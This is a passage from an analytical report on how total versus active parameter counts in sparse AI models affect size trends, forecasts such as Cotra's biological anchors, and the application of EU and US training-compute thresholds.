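| Grok 3 | 3 trillion, from Elon Musk | 2.1 (0.6–6.6) | Yes, if the leak is right |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 3.0 (0.9–9.6) | Probably |
| GPT-5 | None | 2.0 (0.6–6.3) | Probably |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | None | 0.8 (0.3–2.7) | Unclear |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion, open weights | Not needed | No, if the leak is right |

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the clearest case of a model larger than GPT-4. OpenAI declined to say how large it was, but Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) reported that it was the company's largest model yet, so the comparison with GPT-4 doesn't depend on the leak. Its price and its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, also suggest a large model. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens, 15 times GPT-4o's price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports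 a SimpleQA score of 62.5%, against 38.2% for GPT-4o.

Interconnects guesses that GPT-4.5 had 5 to 7 trillion total parameters and about 600 billion active ones, and warns that these figures need "big error bars". The active figure assumes GPT-4.5 was about as sparse as GPT-4. Under the same assumption, GPT-4's leaked active count implies 780 billion to 1.1 trillion active parameters for GPT-4.5, so estimates of the active size can differ widely even when they start from the same total.

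Grok 3 also counts towards the forecast. Musk didn't say whether his figure of 3 trillion parameters was the total or the active count, but the total would be at least 3 trillion either way.

GPT-5 is harder to judge. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI built it by giving extensive further training to a model smaller than GPT-4.5, but that model could still be much larger than GPT-4. The difference between their scores on Li's test suggests that GPT-5 is about three times as large as GPT-4, but GPT-5 was tested with reasoning turned on, which usually raises scores a little. Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 2.1 points more than GPT-4, too small a difference to show which is larger, and Claude models often decline to answer.

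The known sizes of open-weight models do not match the forecast. None of the 16 sparse models Nikolić tested, which include Llama 4 Maverick, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, has more than 1 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro reached 1.6 trillion in April 2026. Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 passed GPT-4's leaked size that summer, a year after Erdil expected the next generation.

The forecast was probably right for the flagship models of the large American companies, which is what Erdil seems to have meant, but wrong if open-weight models count. Only OpenAI and Anthropic can confirm whether it was right about GPT-5 and Claude 4, the two models Erdil named.

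### The second forecast: less than tenfold growth

Erdil also gave about a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after the next generation came out. Counted from mid-2025, the forecast runs until mid-2028, so it is too early to score.

The reasoning was economic. Erdil estimated that existing hardware could serve a model with 100 trillion parameters, but only at 10 to 20 tokens per second and about $3,000 per million output tokens, which is close to the cost of hiring a person for the same work. Models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reason for longer would probably be better value.

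So far, growth has been well within the limit. If the starting point is Grok 3's 3 trillion parameters, the forecast fails only when a frontier model passes 30 trillion. Starting from the guess for GPT-4.5 raises that threshold to between 50 and 70 trillion. Li's highest estimates are about 5.3 trillion for GPT-5.5 Pro and 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5. These could be too high, since Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's original code and, after their corrections, got only 1.5 trillion for GPT-5.5.

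The largest publicly announced models are also under the limit. Musk told investors in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters and launch in early 2026 (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*). In August 2026, he was planning to launch it at the end of the year (Anna, 2026, *What Is Grok 5?*). Even the 10-trillion-parameter model that Musk says is in training would be only about three times as large as Grok 3.

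Companies also don't make every new model larger. Musk put Grok 4.20 at 500 billion parameters, a sixth of the figure for Grok 4. He promoted Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, as "faster, more token-efficient and lower cost" than comparable models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

OpenAI may have done something similar. Li estimates 2 trillion parameters for GPT-5, 0.6 to 1.1 trillion for GPT-5.1, 5.3 and 5.4, and 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5. More refusals could explain the dip, but Li also compared the models' mistakes. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro both got an obscure fact wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, which suggests that they share weights. Between successive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the figure was under 10%, similar to the rate for models from different companies. OpenAI therefore seems to have changed the underlying model several times, and could have changed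 its size too. However, each comparison between successive versions used only 11 to 48 questions.

### A real fall, cheaper serving or a pause

OpenAI could have cut its prices substantially without making its models smaller. Between GPT-4's launch and late 2024, OpenAI's price for input tokens fell from $30 per million to $2.50, a factor of 12. Input prices should mostly reflect active parameters. If OpenAI moved from A100s at 16 bits to H100s at 8 bits, it got nearly five times as much arithmetic per dollar, assuming rents of $1.50 and $2 an hour. Fewer active parameters or a thinner profit margin could explain the remaining factor of about 2.5.

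Output prices don't imply a smaller model either. By Erdil's later calculations, H100s could serve the leaked GPT-4 for $4.53 per million tokens, less than half of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4o, but only at about 60 tokens per second. GPT-4o ran at 100 to 150. That speed is better evidence of a smaller model than the price is, though it isn't proof, because newer chips and 8-bit weights would narrow the gap.

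Others describe the period as a pause between generations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two temporary causes: companies were short of chips, and reasoning training was a cheaper way to improve models. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used around half of them for three months, when OpenAI also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

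Reasoning training made very large pretraining runs less attractive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the same $2 million could give equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon, and applying the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments.

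These arguments are about training compute, but total parameters can grow even when training compute doesn't. A developer can add experts without adding much arithmetic per token, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. The limited memory of the servers available in 2023 and 2024 is a more direct reason to hold down total parameters.

The evidence best fits a combination of a real fall and a pause. OpenAI's main product probably did shrink in total size after GPT-4, while the company went on to build a larger model. GPT-4.5's training data ended in 2023, and Interconnects takes this as a sign that the model had finished training long before its release in 2025. The data's end date is weak evidence of when training finished, but if the inference is right, OpenAI already had a model larger than GPT-4 when Erdil wrote that frontier models had shrunk, and only the models it sold had become smaller.

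Total and active parameter counts for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would show how far sizes fell. Without them, we don't even know whether GPT-4o has more or fewer active parameters than GPT-4. The change at Anthropic is even less certain, because no size has leaked for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or for Claude 3 Opus, the larger model that came before it.

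## Using parameter counts in trend data and forecasts

Epoch AI's database of AI models is the main public record of how model sizes have changed. It covers more than 3,700 models going back to 1950, and many charts of AI growth use its data.

### One column for two counts

The database has a single field for size, which Epoch AI defines as the number of learnable parameters, and no field for active parameters. When a developer doesn't publish a parameter count, Epoch AI tells its staff to add up the parameters in every layer. It has no special rule for experts, so for a sparse model this gives the total parameter count.

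For training compute, the same instructions say to count only the active experts. Both choices are sensible, but a sparse model's entry then pairs a total parameter count with a compute figure based on the active count, and anyone who combines the two gets the wrong answer. By these rules, the entry for DeepSeek-V3 would have 671 billion parameters and about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Estimating training tokens from those two figures with the 6-FLOP rule gives 0.8 trillion, but the model was trained on 14.8 trillion.

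The compute rule for sparse models is fairly new. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last listed as edited in February 2024, has a formula only for dense models. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a revision of the compute and parameter sections in June 2024. The rule may have been added then, but no entry mentions sparsity. By March 2026, the frontier-model file had a "Sparsity" column and the other three files did not, according to DataHub, which republishes Epoch AI's data. The column's only description is "Model sparsity ratio", so a user can't tell whether it means total parameters divided by active parameters or the reverse.

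Some newer trackers report total and active parameters separately. eliebak plots both counts for each sparse model by release date, and Thompson now lists both in the paid version of his table.

Charts that other people make from the data also use its single parameter column. Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) plots the "total number of learnable variables or weights", so a sparse model appears at its total parameter count. In *70 Years of AI*, Malik plots training compute against parameters for the models in Epoch AI's dataset and finds a flatter slope and a wider spread after 2020. Malik concludes that the old scaling relationship broke down and that newer models need less compute per parameter.

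Sparse models alone could produce that pattern. DeepSeek-V3 used about 5 × 10¹² training FLOP per total parameter, while the dense Llama 3.1 405B used about 9 × 10¹³, some 19 times as much. The two used nearly the same amount per active parameter. Malik also points to the Chinchilla result, but that works in the opposite direction, since Chinchilla used over four times as much compute per parameter as Gopher. Malik didn't fit sparse and dense models separately, so it is unknown how much of the flatter slope comes from sparse models.

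### The 2022 study of model sizes

*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) used an early version of the database, with 238 models. Its main trend includes sparse models, but a chart of model size against training compute leaves them out because their "scaling properties are very different". The appendix's list of large language models also has none.

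The study's best-known finding is that language models grew by five orders of magnitude between 2018 and 2022, from 30 million parameters to about 2 trillion. The largest dense language model of the time, Google's PaLM, had 540 billion parameters, which is about 4.3 orders of magnitude above the starting point. The rest of the growth therefore came from sparse models or from recommendation systems, which keep most of their parameters in lookup tables.

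The growth rate depends even more on how the models are grouped:

| Models, 2018 to 2022 | Number | Growth per year | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 129 | About 8-fold | 0.31 |
| Below 20 billion parameters | 102 | About 3-fold | 0.25 |
| Above 70 billion parameters | 27 | None | 0.00 |

The paper also describes how sparse models can distort a trend downward. Among language models above 70 billion parameters, sizes seemed to be falling. Villalobos and colleagues noticed that two sparse models, GShard and Switch, might be responsible, since they had very high parameter counts and appeared near the start of the period. Without them, the trend was flat.

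The "parameter gap" in the title is the shortage of models between 20 and 70 billion parameters. In simulations of steady growth with random variation, a gap this wide had a probability of about 1 in 100,000. The researchers found most support for the explanation that GPT-3 was ten times as large as any earlier language model, so anyone competing with it had to build a model at least that big.

Counting active parameters wouldn't have removed the gap, because the models at its edges, GPT-NeoX (20 billion) and Chinchilla (70 billion), were dense. GShard and Switch-C would have moved from above the gap to below it. But the choice of count matters a lot for later models, because Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro fall inside the old gap by active parameters (32, 37 and 49 billion) and far above it by total parameters.

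### A growth rate from two models

A simple way to get a misleading trend is to draw a line between two famous models. GPT-3 came out in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, and Alibaba announced M6-10T 17 months later with 10 trillion, about 57 times as many:

(10,000 ÷ 175)^(12/17) ≈ 17

That is 17-fold growth a year. The same calculation from GPT-3 to PaLM, which followed 23 months later, gives only 1.8-fold growth a year. The table adds other endpoints and two other measures.

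| From GPT-3 to | Months | Total parameters, change per year | Active parameters, change per year | Training compute, change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M6-10T | 17 | × 17 | Unknown | × 0.3 or less |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (dense, 530 billion) | 17 | × 2.2 | × 2.2 | About × 2 |
| GLaM | 19 | × 3.4 | × 0.7 | × 1.1 |
| PaLM (dense) | 23 | × 1.8 | × 1.8 | × 3.0 |
| Grok 4 | 62 | × 1.7, if Musk's 3 trillion is the total | Unknown | × 4.2 |

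M6-10T and Megatron-Turing NLG both date from October 2021, so the difference between 17-fold and 2.2-fold growth comes entirely from choosing a sparse or a dense model as the endpoint.

M6-10T's training compute must have been well below GPT-3's. Epoch AI lists the V100 chip's peak 16-bit speed as 125 trillion FLOP/s. Even at full speed for the whole 10 days, Alibaba's 512 V100s could have done only 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, about a sixth of the 3.2 × 10²³ used to train GPT-3. The model with the steepest growth in the table therefore used the least training compute.

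The dense pair doesn't give a reliable trend either. It starts at GPT-3, which was about ten times the size of Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, released three months earlier. Starting at Turing-NLG instead raises the growth to PaLM from 1.8-fold to 4.9-fold a year. The parameter counts also miss part of the increase in training compute, because PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens and GPT-3 on 300 billion.

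Separate columns for total and active parameters would have made the problem obvious. From GPT-3 to GLaM, the total more than tripled each year while the active count fell by about 30% a year. The two growth rates can differ just as much when both models are sparse. From GShard to GLaM, the total grew 1.6-fold a year and the active count grew 16-fold.

### The 100-trillion-parameter GPT-4

The most widely shared size forecast of the period came from Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras. He told Wired that, based on conversations with OpenAI, GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and wouldn't be ready for several years (Knight, 2021, *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*). In August 2021, Cerebras announced that a cluster of its machines could support models with up to 120 trillion parameters, which it called "brain-scale" (VentureBeat,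 2021). Feldman also told Wired that the company had used "synthetic parameters" and hadn't trained a model.

*GPT-4*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, explains how this remark spread. In September 2021, its writer published an article with the number in the headline. The article got 100,000 views, and the writer now regrets it. "About 100 trillion" became "100 trillion", and "several years" became "a few years".

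Sam Altman denied the figure soon afterwards in an online question-and-answer session. According to The Decoder, he said a model of that size was a long way off and OpenAI wasn't aiming for it with GPT-4. But he had asked the audience not to share what he said, and the newsletter's writer didn't publish a correction until April 2022. After ChatGPT came out that November, charts showing GPT-3 as a tiny dot and GPT-4 as a huge circle spread much further than the original article. Two of them together got about 5 million views.

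Altman called the rumoured size "complete bullshit" in a January 2023 interview, Futurism reported, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, posted a parody of the chart. GPT-4's leaked total is 1.8 trillion parameters, less than a fiftieth of the rumoured figure.

A rough compute estimate would have been a good reason for doubt. At GPT-3's low ratio of 1.7 tokens per parameter, a dense model with 100 trillion parameters would take about 10²⁹ FLOP to train. That is 200 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out two years after GPT-4. (A very sparse model could store that many parameters with much less training, but then the comparison with GPT-3 would mean little.)

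There is little reason to blame sparse models for the rumour, which started before Alibaba announced M6-10T. There is also no sign that the people who spread it were extrapolating from anything. Still, extending the 17-fold line from M6-10T puts a 100-trillion-parameter model in August 2022, while the 1.8-fold line from PaLM puts it in early 2031, so someone who had seen only the steeper line might well have found Feldman's number plausible.

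### Parameters and synapses

Parameter counts appealed to people partly because they could be compared with the size of a brain. Tom's Hardware compared Cerebras's 120 trillion parameters with the brain's number of synapses, the connections between neurons. Publicity for BaGuaLu's 174 trillion made the same comparison a few months later, though neither figure was the size of a trained model.

The comparison is loose even for finished models. Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain run from about 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, so Cerebras's figure could be anywhere from about an eighth of a brain's total to slightly more than it. It is also unclear whether to count total or active parameters. Kimi K3's total parameters equal 0.3% of 1,000 trillion synapses, and its active parameters equal 0.01%. Neither percentage is a good measure of ability, because synapses and parameters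 do different jobs and nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse.

Synapse counts are more useful for estimating how much computation a brain does. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the usual reasoning that about 10¹⁵ synapses each fire about once a second and each firing is equivalent to roughly one FLOP, for a total of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Because this is a rate of computation, if it corresponds to either parameter count, it's the active one.

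### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used this kind of estimate to forecast when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra forecast training compute in FLOP and didn't extrapolate the parameter counts of record models. Most of the sparse models that set parameter-count records came after the report.

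Parameter counts enter some of the calculations. The report has six anchors, according to Epoch AI's summary, and two of them need no parameter count. The evolution anchor is the computation that nervous systems performed over the whole of evolution, and the lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32. Since 32 years is about a billion seconds, a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP, before any adjustments.

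For the three neural network anchors, the calculation is approximately:

training compute ≈ *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*

*F* is the FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra based *F* on the brain. *P* is the parameter count, *K* is the number of training examples needed per parameter, and *H* is the length of each example in subjective seconds. The three anchors differ in *H*. The sixth, the genome anchor, takes *P* from the size of the human genome instead.

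In the neural network anchors, Cotra chose a *P* typical of networks that run at *F*. This is the only place where sparsity could matter. At DeepSeek-V3's total-to-active ratio of 18, using the total parameter count for *P* would multiply the training requirement by 18 and delay the forecast date, while using the active count would leave the requirement roughly unchanged.

The total is probably the wrong value for *P*, which is used to determine how much training data the model needs. Under the law from *Parameters vs FLOPs*, a sparse model needs about as much text as the smaller dense model that matches it. More likely, sparse designs reduce the compute requirement by getting the same ability from less arithmetic. Cotra's forecast accounts for that kind of algorithmic progress separately.

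So it is only supposition that sparse models distorted this forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who found a different error: Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, which combines spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency. Sparse designs may account for some of the efficiency growth that the forecast missed, but that would be a mistake about the speed of progress, not about how to count parameters.

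### Building a clean series

1. Choose the measure to fit the question. Total parameters suit questions about memory, active parameters suit arithmetic per token, and training compute suits claims about how much effort developers are putting in. For claims about ability, use test results. Altman made a similar point in April 2023, when he said that OpenAI cared about capability more than parameter count, according to Fortune (2023).
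2. Keep a column for each parameter count. Enter the same number in both only if the model is dense, and leave the active count blank if nobody has published it.
3. Mark every figure as disclosed, calculated, leaked or guessed. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) puts a question mark beside its least certain points, and Our World in Data has a compute chart that colours reported and estimated values differently.
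4. Put unfinished runs on a separate list. The parameter counts in Malik's copy of the data go up to 10¹⁴, which only demonstrations such as BaGuaLu's have reached.
5. Decide which models belong before fitting anything, and keep to that rule. A series of record holders, a series of all notable models and a series of the largest few will give different slopes. Even the label "frontier" can shift: Epoch AI's database page defined it in September 2025 as the top 10 models by training compute at release, and its current documentation says the top 5.
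6. Fit the line to all the points, then again without the sparse models and without the first and last points. If the slope changes a lot, publish the range.

A clean entry for M6-10T would list 10 trillion total parameters, mark the active count as not stated, give training compute as at most 5.5 × 10²² FLOP (calculated from chips and time), and describe the run as a short demonstration. These details would keep readers from mistaking the model for the successor to GPT-3.

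Training compute has its own problems, but it is the best of these measures for tracking growth in effort, and its trend is steadier. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010 for notable models and about 5-fold a year since 2020 for frontier language models, with a 90% range of 4 to 6.

The first is missing data. In the current database, 64% of models have a parameter count and only 38% have a compute figure. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023. Some compute figures for closed models come from benchmark scores, and Epoch AI warns against using them to study how compute affects scores, because that would be circular. The database has a field for filtering them out.

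Compute also doesn't measure how well a developer used it. The 2025 forecast extrapolated growth of 4.6-fold a year to project about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models were below that threshold, including some that set performance records. A compute series would rank those models below Grok 3 and Grok 4, which are older and, if Epoch AI's estimates are right, used several times as much training compute.

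## Applying legal thresholds to sparse models

Most laws on powerful AI models use training compute to decide which models they cover. For a sparse model, compute depends on the active parameters, so anyone who calculates it from the total may wrongly conclude that a law covers the model. The EU's AI Act and a revoked US executive order also mention parameter counts, without specifying total or active.

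| Rule | Compute line (operations) | Duties for models above the line | Parameter count in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³, from guidelines | Documentation, copyright policy | At least a billion, in a recital |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Risk assessment, incident reports, security | One criterion for designation |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Safety framework, transparency and incident reports | None |
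| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's | None |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | At least tens of billions |

### The European rules

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider then has extra duties because of the "systemic risk" such models can pose. The provider can contest the presumption but must supply the evidence, and safety measures are not grounds for exemption.

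The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. The number of parameters comes first on the list, followed by measures such as dataset size, training compute, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act doesn't specify whether to count total or active parameters, but this does little harm because an official weighs the criteria together. For a sparse model, it is sensible to give both counts.

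The billion-parameter figure comes from recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Under that recital, models with at least a billion parameters that were trained on a large amount of data are general enough to count as general-purpose. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission turned this into a compute threshold. A model is normally general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. The Commission chose compute because it combines parameters and training examples in one number.

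That choice also removes most of the ambiguity for sparse models. Google's Switch-C has 1.6 trillion total parameters and about 1.5 billion active ones, so it exceeds the recital's threshold by either count. But its first 500,000 training steps took under 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a twentieth of the guideline's threshold.

Under the guidelines' annex, providers can estimate compute from their hardware or by multiplying the number of training passes by the operations in each. The annex also gives a shortcut, 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is total parameters and *D* is training tokens, but the Commission offers it only for "some dense" language models. For a sparse model, providers need the general formula of passes times operations, which gives roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens.

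A footnote on when the shortcut works seems to contain a slip. It requires the number of parameters to be much larger than a twelfth of the context length, which is true of practically any language model. The 2020 paper by Kaplan's team that the Commission cites uses the model's width instead of the number of parameters. At a context of 131,072 tokens, a twelfth is about 10,900, more than DeepSeek-V3's width of 7,168, so the computation for attention would be too large to ignore, which anyone relying on the footnote would miss.

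For the 10²⁵ line, the Commission counts nearly all compute that contributed to the model's abilities. Providers have to include fine-tuning, privately held synthetic data and the training of any earlier model whose weights they reused. They can leave out:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and safety tests
- experiments that only taught the staff something
- the training of teacher models and reward models (which score answers during reinforcement learning)
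- recomputed activations

Operations count equally at 8 and 16 bits. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement.

Providers must make this estimate before the main pretraining run. If they expect to cross 10²⁵ FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks and state the compute to two significant figures. If not, they must keep monitoring the compute, since later training can take the model over the threshold. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

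### The American rules

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The law sets no parameter threshold and doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation.

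The law covers a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the compute threshold. The heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. Lawmakers raised that figure from $100 million and excluded models below the compute threshold to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025).

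The law's main duties apply only to frontier models, even for large companies. Developers must report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models within 15 days, but the law only encourages them to report incidents involving their other models. A company with one model above 10²⁶ operations therefore has no duty to report an incident involving another model below that threshold.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier AI laws: California, New York and Illinois. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes to bring it closer to California's SB 53. Both laws set their compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The version of the RAISE Act the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The amended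 text may treat distillation differently, so it is worth checking before relying on that clause.

President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, introduced the 10²⁶ figure to US rules. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" required at least tens of billions of parameters. Whether a sparse model meets that size requirement can depend on which parameters are counted. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would meet it with its 117 billion total parameters but not with its 5.1 billion active ones.

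Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

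### Working out which side a model is on

1. Look up the line and which stages of training the law counts.
2. Estimate the compute for those stages from the active parameters, as a range.
3. Compare the whole range with the line. If the line falls inside the range, say that the result is uncertain.
4. Check the other conditions, such as revenue, release date and the possibility of designation.

For DeepSeek-V3, the earlier calculation from active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 4.0 × 10²⁴ with attention and later training. Both are well below the European threshold of 10²⁵. Using total parameters by mistake gives 6.0 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold.

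| Model | Using active parameters (FLOP) | Using total parameters (FLOP) | Effect of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | Crosses 10²⁵ |
| MAI-Base-1 | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | Crosses 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | Crosses 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | None |

The usual formula puts V4-Pro just below the European threshold of 10²⁵, using the table's inputs of 49 billion active parameters and the 33 trillion tokens in Thompson's list. Another 3% of compute would take it over, and attention or reinforcement learning could easily add that much, so V4-Pro is probably above the threshold. Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 would need 30 to 43% more than its pretraining compute to cross it, and its reinforcement learning may or may not have used that much.

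When the token count is unknown, it helps to calculate how many tokens would bring the model to the line. For Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, the sum for the European line is:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) = 16 trillion tokens

California's threshold is ten times as high, so K3 would need 160 trillion tokens to reach it. Mistakenly using K3's 2.8 trillion total parameters would cut the token counts to 0.6 trillion for the European threshold and 6 trillion for California's. Recent large models have trained on about 15 to 35 trillion tokens. If K3 is similar, it is probably above the European threshold. It is probably also well below California's, unless its later training took several times as much compute as its pretraining.

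By the same formula, a model trained on 33 trillion tokens needs about 50 billion active parameters to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and 500 billion to reach 10²⁶. A sparse model with a few trillion total parameters can easily have fewer than 500 billion active.

### Modifying someone else's model

In Europe, a company that modifies a model can become its legal provider. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train it on nearly 5 trillion more tokens.

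Mixing the two parameter counts makes this limit far too generous. A company that estimates V3's original compute from its total parameters will put the limit at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it then measures its own compute correctly from chip-hours, it could do 18 times as much training as the guideline allows before it thinks the duties apply. (Using the total for both would cancel the error.)

If the company can't know or estimate the compute used to train the original model, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model outside the systemic-risk class, that is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. Further training of V3 would reach this limit after 150 billion tokens. A company that can estimate V3's original training compute gets a limit about 33 times as high.

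A modification can greatly change a model's abilities without reaching the one-third threshold. Turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 took about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3, so an outside company that did the same would have stayed far below a third. The Commission could still treat that company as the provider, because it calls the threshold indicative and the underlying criterion is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. When the original provider does the work, as DeepSeek did, the Commission treats it as further development of the same model and adds up the compute.

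### Does sparsity let capable models slip under the line?

A comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B suggests that a training-compute threshold can cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model beat the dense Llama model on most benchmarks. V3 took less than a tenth of the compute to train, which puts it below the European threshold, while Llama is above it.

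Sparsity alone could explain much of that gap. The Ling team's experiments suggest that a very sparse model needs about a seventh of the compute of an equally good dense one. If that held at much larger scales, a sparse model could match a dense model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP while using about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But V3 came out five months after the Llama model, and DeepSeek had improved its data and training methods. No one has separated the effects of these improvements from the effect of sparsity for these two models.

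Sparse models can still exceed legal compute thresholds. GPT-4, which is sparse according to leaked details, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate. A correct count includes all the arithmetic the chips did to train the model, whether or not it is sparse. Sparsity lets a developer get more ability from the same amount of compute, as do better data and training methods.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is good evidence that capable models can fall below California's threshold. The disclosure doesn't show that sparsity is the reason, since Anthropic hasn't published the models' total or active sizes.

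Anthropic's Sam McCandlish concluded from the disclosure that regulators should consider not just training compute but also what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He argued that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. He also said the 10²⁶ threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules.

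How serious this objection is depends on what else the law provides. In Europe, the Commission can designate a capable model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, so it could still designate DeepSeek-V3 despite the model's low training compute. California's definition has no such provision, so a model below 10²⁶ operations isn't a frontier model there, however capable it is.

### The wider case against compute lines

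Writing with policy staff at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI makes three criticisms of compute thresholds, none of which depends on sparsity.

Some kinds of training add much more ability per FLOP than others. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77% on the science test GPQA Diamond at its high setting, while GPT-4o scored 48%. Epoch AI guesses that o1 started from GPT-4o and that the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Adding that much to a legal compute total would barely change it.

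Developers also use compute to train teacher and reward models and to generate synthetic data, and the rules often leave some of it out. This omission gives them a more direct way than sparsity to stay under a compute threshold. A company could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train an unreleased teacher and then sell a much smaller student. The Commission wouldn't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total.

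Third, tools such as web search or a coding environment can make a finished model more capable without any further training.

Epoch AI treats ordinary algorithmic progress in pretraining as an easier problem, which regulators could handle by updating the threshold from time to time. Sparse design is progress of this kind, and it gives regulators a reason to revisit a threshold they chose with dense models in mind. Distillation and reasoning training are more difficult to handle because they make it harder to choose any threshold.

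Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A model above the threshold would trigger notification and closer examination, such as capability tests, and the results would help determine what precautions the developer has to take. Heim and Koessler expect regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

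Compute has strengths that support this defence, some of which Epoch AI also accepts. Developers plan a model's compute before training, inspectors can check it afterwards, and the figure is comparable across companies. But a first filter can only help if it misses few dangerous models. If the first duties are light, a low threshold makes more sense than a high one, because covering too many harmless models gives their developers some paperwork, while a dangerous model that the threshold misses may go unexamined.

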